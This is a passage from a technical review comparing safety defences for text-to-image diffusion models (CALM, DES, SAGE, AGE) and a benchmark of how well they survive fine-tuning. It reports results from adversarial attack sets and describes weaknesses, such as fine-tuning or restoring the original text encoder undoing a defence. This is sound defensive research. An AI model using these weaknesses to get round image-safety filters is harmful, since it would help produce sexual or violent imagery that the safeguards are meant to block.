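**Editing the text.** For each chosen category, CALM averages the differences between unsafe and benign terms to get a direction q of length 1. It edits a token h only if qᵀh + 0.05‖h‖ is positive. With one category, the edited token is

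h′ = h − (qᵀh + 0.05‖h‖)q

This is the smallest move that puts the token slightly on the benign side. With made-up values for tokens of length 1, the edits would be:

| Token | Position along q before | Position after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| stabbed | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| alley | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| sunny | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

"Stabbed" moves nine times as far as "alley", so the edit concentrates on the harmful word. But "alley" still moves, even though it has no harmful component, because the rule requires a small margin. CALM may therefore slightly change many harmless words once the gate opens.

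Harmful content can still appear while the picture forms, so CALM corrects the denoising. It compares the noise estimates for a category's unsafe and benign terms, then removes the part of the prompt's guidance that points towards the unsafe side. It does this separately at each location in the picture during the first 30% of the steps, and the correction is never larger than the guidance.

CALM's gate probably opens for some harmless prompts too. Its own list of unsafe terms includes "bleeding" and "skinning", which Park and colleagues also list as safety-adjacent, under medical emergencies and butchery. If a first-aid instructor asked for an image of a bleeding wound, the gate would probably open and CALM would move "bleeding" towards "redness".

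### How well does CALM work?

Park and colleagues compared CALM with other defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three sets of adversarial prompts designed to produce nudity and 10,000 images generated from COCO captions. Text match is a CLIP-based score.

| Defence | Ring-A-Bell ASR, % | UnlearnDiffAtk ASR, % | MMA-Diffusion ASR, % | COCO FID | COCO text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 79.7 | 80.2 | 96.2 | 24.53 | 0.312 |
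| Safe Latent Diffusion | 64.6 | 69.0 | 93.6 | 28.93 | 0.306 |
| SafeCLIP | 58.2 | 56.9 | 62.4 | 25.87 | 0.309 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 28.4 | 60.3 | 26.44 | 0.308 |
| UCE | 11.4 | 26.5 | 41.4 | 25.29 | 0.303 |
| CALM | 7.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 24.68 | 0.309 |

CALM had the lowest ASR in all three tests, with an FID very close to the base model's. The improvement was largest on MMA-Diffusion, where every other defence in the table let through more than 40% of attacks. CALM also lowered ASR on newer generators in the Ring-A-Bell test, from 69.6% to 24.1% on SDXL and from 62.0% to 19.0% on OmniGen2. The drop was smaller on FLUX.1, from 73.4% to 43.0%.

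The exact word pairs don't seem to matter much for safety. When Gemini and Qwen3-8B wrote new banks from the same instructions, ASR on the three attack sets ranged from 1.0% to 21.3%, broadly similar to the original bank's results. Those tests didn't include harmless captions, so a different bank might still affect drift.

Park and colleagues also tested what each part of CALM contributes by removing it, using three trials of 30 attack prompts. The full method had an average ASR of 6.7%. This rose to 28.9% without the text edit and to 10.0% without the denoising correction. The text edit clearly contributes the most. The increase without the denoising correction averages one image per trial, so it could easily be chance.

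When CALM acted on all seven categories instead of three, the attack success rate stayed at 6.7% and text match fell only from 0.268 to 0.263. Routing therefore did little for attack prompts. The ablation included no harmless prompts, which routing is mainly meant to protect.

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* provides some further evidence that routing helps. It tested separate steering directions for each category on Flux1-Schnell. When the researchers supplied the correct category for each harmful prompt, these directions gave a lower ASR than a single direction did, with a similar text match. A real router has to predict the category, and choosing too narrowly can weaken the defence. When Park and colleagues restricted SAFREE to the single most likely category, its ASR on Ring-A-Bell rose from 27.8% to 72.2%, though the same change lowered Safe Latent Diffusion's ASR from 64.6%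 to 48.1%.

Park and colleagues compared embeddings and found that routed edits disturbed benign terms less than a global edit did. They didn't test harmless images with any structured score. CALM may well cause less drift than the other defences in the table, but this evidence wouldn't reveal a wrong count or a missing wound in an image.

The 150 safety-adjacent terms are already a suitable set of prompts. On the hardware used, Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 5.5 seconds per image without CALM and 7.7 seconds with it, so generating one image per term with and without the defence would take about 33 minutes.

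## Can training make a model safer without changing its other images?

CALM and other steering methods intervene every time the model draws a picture. Training changes the model once, before anyone uses it, so it doesn't slow generation down. But a retrained model has no gate, so the change affects every prompt. Developers therefore have to limit drift through the training objective, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. It usually has two parts:

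objective = safety loss + λ × preservation loss

The safety loss is large when a harmful prompt's embedding is far from a chosen safe target. The preservation loss is the usual penalty for moving benign embeddings, and λ sets its weight.

### How DES retrains the text encoder

Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, introduced DES, the defence that stopped nearly all attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but lowered its TIFA score by 6.2%. For each unsafe prompt in their training set, they find the safe prompt whose embedding is least similar to it. They then subtract the direction of the word "nudity":

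t = s\* − α × n/‖n‖

Here t is the target, s\* is the embedding of the least similar safe prompt, n is the embedding of "nudity", and α sets how much of n to subtract. The subtraction matters because even these safe prompts were slightly similar to "nudity". A large enough α makes the targets point away from "nudity".

The target can be unrelated to the request. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, an attack prompt produces a painting of a fox. The result is safe, but it omits any harmless parts of the request, such as the bedroom behind a nude figure.

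Training moves each unsafe embedding towards its target. It also moves "nudity" itself towards the embedding of an empty prompt, so that attackers can't extract its meaning and add it to other prompts. The preservation loss for a benign prompt is

[1 − cos(s̃, s)] + [1 − cos(s̃ + α × n/‖n‖, s)]

where s is the prompt's original embedding and s̃ is its new one. The plain comparison on the left keeps the embedding in place. The shifted comparison on the right first adds some nudity to the new embedding.

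Ahn and Jung designed the shifted comparison in DES to protect clearly safe prompts more than ambiguous ones, such as a request for a picture of a life-drawing class. If the shift is as long as the embedding, a prompt at right angles to the nudity direction starts with a shifted loss of 0.29, while one at 60 degrees starts with 0.13.

Because of the shifted comparison, the objective also pushes benign embeddings somewhat out of place. The shifted comparison reaches zero only if the new embedding has moved away from nudity by enough to cancel the shift, while the plain comparison reaches zero only if the embedding still points in its original direction. Both can be zero only for a prompt whose embedding points exactly along the nudity direction.

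Training with DES on Stable Diffusion takes 90 seconds. Ahn and Jung also applied DES to FLUX.1 by retraining each of its text encoders separately, which cut the average attack success rate over four sets of attack prompts from 56.4% to 8.9%. They report that FID and CLIPScore stayed close to the original model's, but these scores were also good for DES on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### The two penalties that SAGE adds

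SAGE, the defence that Yousaf and colleagues built on DES, adds one penalty for squeezing benign embeddings together and another for disturbing the similarities between neighbouring prompts.

The spread penalty is

max(0, S₀ − S)

where S₀ is the spread of benign embeddings in the original encoder and S is their spread in the new one. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would give a penalty of 0.10, while a rise to 0.60 would give none. When the researchers penalised growth too, the average ASR was 2.4% instead of 1.1%, and CLIPScore was 25.9 instead of 26.4. They think the encoder needs some freedom to rearrange prompts as it becomes safer.

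The neighbour penalty is

1 − (1/|K|) Σ c(i,j) × c₀(i,j)

Each pair in K consists of a benign prompt and one of its 15 nearest neighbours in the original encoder. For each pair, c₀ is the original cosine similarity and c is the new one, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The sum divided by |K| is therefore the correlation between old and new similarities, and the penalty is 0 when they are perfectly correlated. If "three dogs" was closer to "three golden retrievers" than "two golden retrievers" was, the penalty encourages the encoder to keep it closer.

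The neighbour penalty can't detect a change that squeezes all the prompts together evenly. If three similarities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 become 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the correlation between the old and new values is still 1, although the prompts have become harder to tell apart. The spread penalty covers this case.

Preserving old similarities can also restore harmful meaning. For example, two benign prompts about people in bed may have similar embeddings partly because both contain a small nudity component. To avoid this, Yousaf and colleagues add the original "nudity" embedding to every new embedding before calculating c. This probably helps because the added embedding supplies the shared nudity component, so the encoder can match the old similarities without relearning that component.

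In a test on smaller prompt sets, removing the shift raised the average attack success rate from 1.1% to 4.3% and the number of successful Ring-A-Bell attacks from 3 to 15 out of 107. CLIPScore improved only from 26.4 to 26.5. This suggests that restoring the structure of harmless prompts can weaken a defence if nothing keeps the harmful part out.

### Did the recovered meaning cost safety?

Yousaf and colleagues added the penalties to DES separately and then together, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with sexual content as the target:

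| Model | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID (lower is better) | Average ASR, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6 |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| DES + spread penalty | 74.5 | 26.2 | 15.74 | 1.1 |
| DES + neighbour penalty | 76.0 | 26.2 | 15.99 | 1.7 |
| SAGE (both penalties) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2 |

SAGE recovered 3.8 of the 4.7 TIFA points DES had lost, while ASR rose by only 0.2 points. Most of the drift DES caused was therefore unnecessary for safety, at least on these tests. SAGE also recovered most of what DES had lost on long prompts, scoring 53.0 against the base model's 56.1.

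SAGE recovered more of the loss on food questions than on counting. On food questions, where DES had lost most, SAGE scored 83.5%, close to the base model's 84.1%. On counting, it scored 61.1%, compared with 59.3% for DES and 63.6% for the base model. SAGE's counting score on GenEval was also 2.5 points below the base model's. Someone who asks for three retrievers may therefore get the wrong number slightly more often with SAGE than without a defence.

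The table doesn't show that both penalties are necessary. The neighbour penalty alone scored 0.6 points higher than SAGE on TIFA, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Its higher ASR could also be due to chance. For instance, two of the 124 SneakyPrompt attacks succeeded against it, compared with one against SAGE.

A more serious concern is how the researchers chose the number of neighbours. Of the seven values they tried, 5 neighbours gave an average ASR of 3.8%, 15 gave 1.1%, 20 gave 3.3%, 50 gave 1.4% and 75 gave 4.1%. The true effect is unlikely to vary so irregularly, so much of the difference is probably random variation between training runs. The researchers also picked 15 using some of the same attack prompts that appear in the final results. The reported 1.2% is therefore probably optimistic, and another training run might well give 3% or 4%, though that would still be a very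 large improvement on 67.6%.

SAGE also resisted U3-Attack, which searches for text strings whose embeddings match those of an unsafe phrase. The attack's success rate, measured with Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, was 84.5% on the base model, 6.8% with AdvUnlearn and 1.3% with SAGE.

### SAGE on other harms and another model

The results are less impressive outside the main tests. To cover violence and illegal activity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yousaf and colleagues added 8,931 prompt pairs and replaced the single "nudity" direction with several, including "nudity", "blood" and "politics". The average attack success rate on I2P prompts fell from 30.1% to 1.4%, compared with 2.2% for DES.

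The broader version of SAGE has no TIFA score, but its CLIPScore was only 24.9. In the comparison of eight defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, STEREO had a similar CLIPScore (24.6) and lost 8.4% on TIFA. The broader version of SAGE may therefore cause much more drift than the version for nudity. Directions for "blood" and "politics" could easily affect harmless pictures of a blood donation or an election rally.

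SAGE's advantage over DES in CLIPScore is also doubtful. Yousaf and colleagues measured 24.7 for DES, but Ahn and Jung reported 24.9 for their own broader version of DES, the same score as SAGE.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE lowered TIFA from 79.1 to 75.7. ASR averaged 12.2% and was 30.8% on Ring-A-Bell. The drop in TIFA was nearly four times as large as on version 1.4, and ten times as many attacks succeeded. Version 2.1 has a different text encoder, so settings chosen for 1.4 may not suit it. The researchers didn't test DES on this model, so it is unclear how much the two penalties helped.

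Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE can't repair drift caused by defences that edit the denoiser. A developer using one of those defences can still reduce the drift by carefully choosing what the model draws instead of the harmful concept.

### Which concept should replace the harmful one?

Concept erasure usually trains the denoiser to treat the unwanted concept as something else. Many methods use the same replacement for every concept, such as an empty prompt or "a photo". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares different replacements on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. The researchers generated 500 images per concept and checked whether the concept was among an image classifier's top five predictions.

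In each group, they tested seven replacements for the erased concept: a synonym, two related concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. The synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target least effectively. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A broader category, such as "dog" for "English springer", still harmed other breeds.

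The best replacement was a closely related concept that wasn't a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck". Intuitively, the model needs to change less to draw a different spaniel than to draw nothing in particular.

The paper's own method, AGE, searches for such a replacement automatically. During training, it looks for the replacement r that makes the following sum largest, while adjusting the model's weights to make the sum smallest:

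‖ε′(e) − ε(r)‖² + λ‖ε′(r) − ε(r)‖²

Here e is the concept to erase, ε is the original model's noise estimate, and ε′ is the edited model's. The left-hand distance is small for synonyms of e, so the search avoids them. The right-hand distance is large for concepts that the edit disturbs, which tend to be closely related to e. To save computation, AGE considers only the 100 candidates most similar to e.

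The researchers then erased five of ten easily recognised classes at once and repeated this with four different selections. The table gives the averages:

| Method | Erased classes not detected, % (higher is better) | Other classes detected, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| UCE | 100.0 | 49.5 |
| ESD | 88.9 | 56.1 |
| MACE | 97.6 | 72.8 |
| AP | 96.1 | 79.9 |
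| AGE | 95.7 | 95.6 |

AGE preserved the other classes best, almost at the base model's level, and it erased nearly as thoroughly as AP, which was second best at preserving them. UCE did the most damage here but the least in the tests by Saha and colleagues and by Amara and colleagues, possibly because here it had to erase five concepts together.

AGE's success depends on the list of candidates. With a list that ChatGPT wrote, AGE preserved 96.5% of the other classes in one test but erased only 41.8% of its targets. The candidates for "church" included "chapel", which is nearly a synonym. The trade-off also returned when the researchers erased all 25 concepts at once. Using ImageNet's class names as candidates, AGE preserved 91.8% of other concepts and erased 65.6% of its targets, while ESD preserved 72.1% and erased 78.3%.

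For nudity, the search selected replacements such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". A detector found exposed body parts in 1.53% of AGE's images from I2P prompts, slightly below AP's 1.70%, and AGE also had the best FID. These tests didn't include attack prompts or a structured score, so they give little evidence about whether the rule about close relatives works for a real safety defence.

Text-encoder defences don't clearly follow the rule. DES chooses the most distant safe prompt because Ahn and Jung assumed that a larger move would be harder to undo. SafeRCLIP moves unsafe prompts to nearby safe ones, yet it did much worse than DES on both TIFA and ASR. The two methods also differ in other ways, so a version of DES with closer targets would be a better test. In *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a close replacement in a more targeted way. They train a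 separate module, applied after the text encoder, to turn "a nude person" into "a dressed person". The module scores each word for harm and changes low-scoring words as little as possible.

### Does the safety survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Many people train an open model further after its release, perhaps so that it can draw in a house style or understand another language. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this fine-tuning weakens a defence even when the new images are harmless. They fine-tuned eleven defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of about 5,000 captioned images. The general set came from COCO, and other sets had captions in Arabic, French, Spanish or Hindi, or contained artwork or medical images. In the main setting, they retrained the whole denoiser.

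SPQR combines four scores:

- **Safety:** S = 1 − h/100, where h is the percentage of images from harmful prompts that two automated detectors judge harmful.
- **Prompt adherence:** P is CLIPScore divided by the score of undefended Stable Diffusion 3.
- **Quality:** Q is FID, rescaled so that the best method scores close to 1 and the worst close to 0.
- **Robustness:** R = 1/(1 + exp(h_after − h_before)), which compares harm before and after fine-tuning.

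The combined score is their harmonic mean:

SPQR = 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R)

SPQR is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its component scores is low. AdvUnlearn scored 0.894, 0.953, 0.780 and 0.159, which gives an ordinary average of 0.70 but an SPQR of 0.41.

| Defence | R, general images | R, other languages | R, art and medicine | SPQR, general images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.956 |
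| UCE | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 | 0.940 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 | 0.866 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.872 | 0.809 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 | 0.411 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.335 | 0.392 |

RECE and UCE held up best on general images, and fine-tuning with captions in other languages tended to do the most damage. UCE kept a combined score of at least 0.93 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. But its robustness on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.942 to 0.384 when the researchers measured harm with Ring-A-Bell attacks, while RECE's fell only to 0.727. However, RECE wasn't especially safe to begin with, and let through 18.1% of attacks in Yousaf and colleagues' tests.

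Lighter fine-tuning often did less damage. With LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, STEREO's robustness was 0.923 instead of 0.383. But AdvUnlearn's was even lower than before, at 0.087.

The robustness scores are hard to convert into a number of harmful images. Under the printed formula, 0.5 means no change, and AdvUnlearn's 0.159 means an increase of only about 1.7 percentage points. But the formula can't produce SalUn's score of 1.000 with LoRA. SalUn's safety score of 0.998 left at most 0.2 percentage points of harm to remove, so its robustness could be no higher than 0.55. Either the researchers used a different formula, or they measured safety and robustness on different prompts. The rankings may still be informative, but the scores don't show how much safety was lost.

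### Do gains in fidelity last alongside safety?

Fine-tuning on general images improved FID for all eleven defences, and CLIPScore rose or stayed the same. AdvUnlearn's CLIPScore rose by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1 while its safety got worse. A developer who checked only image quality and text match would think the fine-tuning had gone well.

Fine-tuning may improve fidelity partly by undoing the defence, which would restore both harmless and harmful meanings. RECE fits this explanation, since its CLIPScore didn't change and it kept its safety. EraseDiff fits less well, because it had the largest gain in CLIPScore but a robustness of 0.726, far above AdvUnlearn's. Alam and colleagues didn't use a structured score, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning repaired details such as counts and colours.

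The eleven methods tested didn't include DES or SAGE either. AdvUnlearn was the only one that retrains the text encoder, as DES and SAGE do, and it did badly in every setting. That is worrying for SAGE, though one method is weak evidence about all methods that retrain the text encoder. SAGE leaves the denoiser's ability to draw nudity intact, so fine-tuning the denoiser might reconnect that ability to the new embeddings. Anyone with the model's files could also restore the original text encoder.

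A company that fine-tunes its own model could repeat the safety training afterwards. Alam and colleagues tried this and restored 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN. They didn't report how much the second round changed harmless images.
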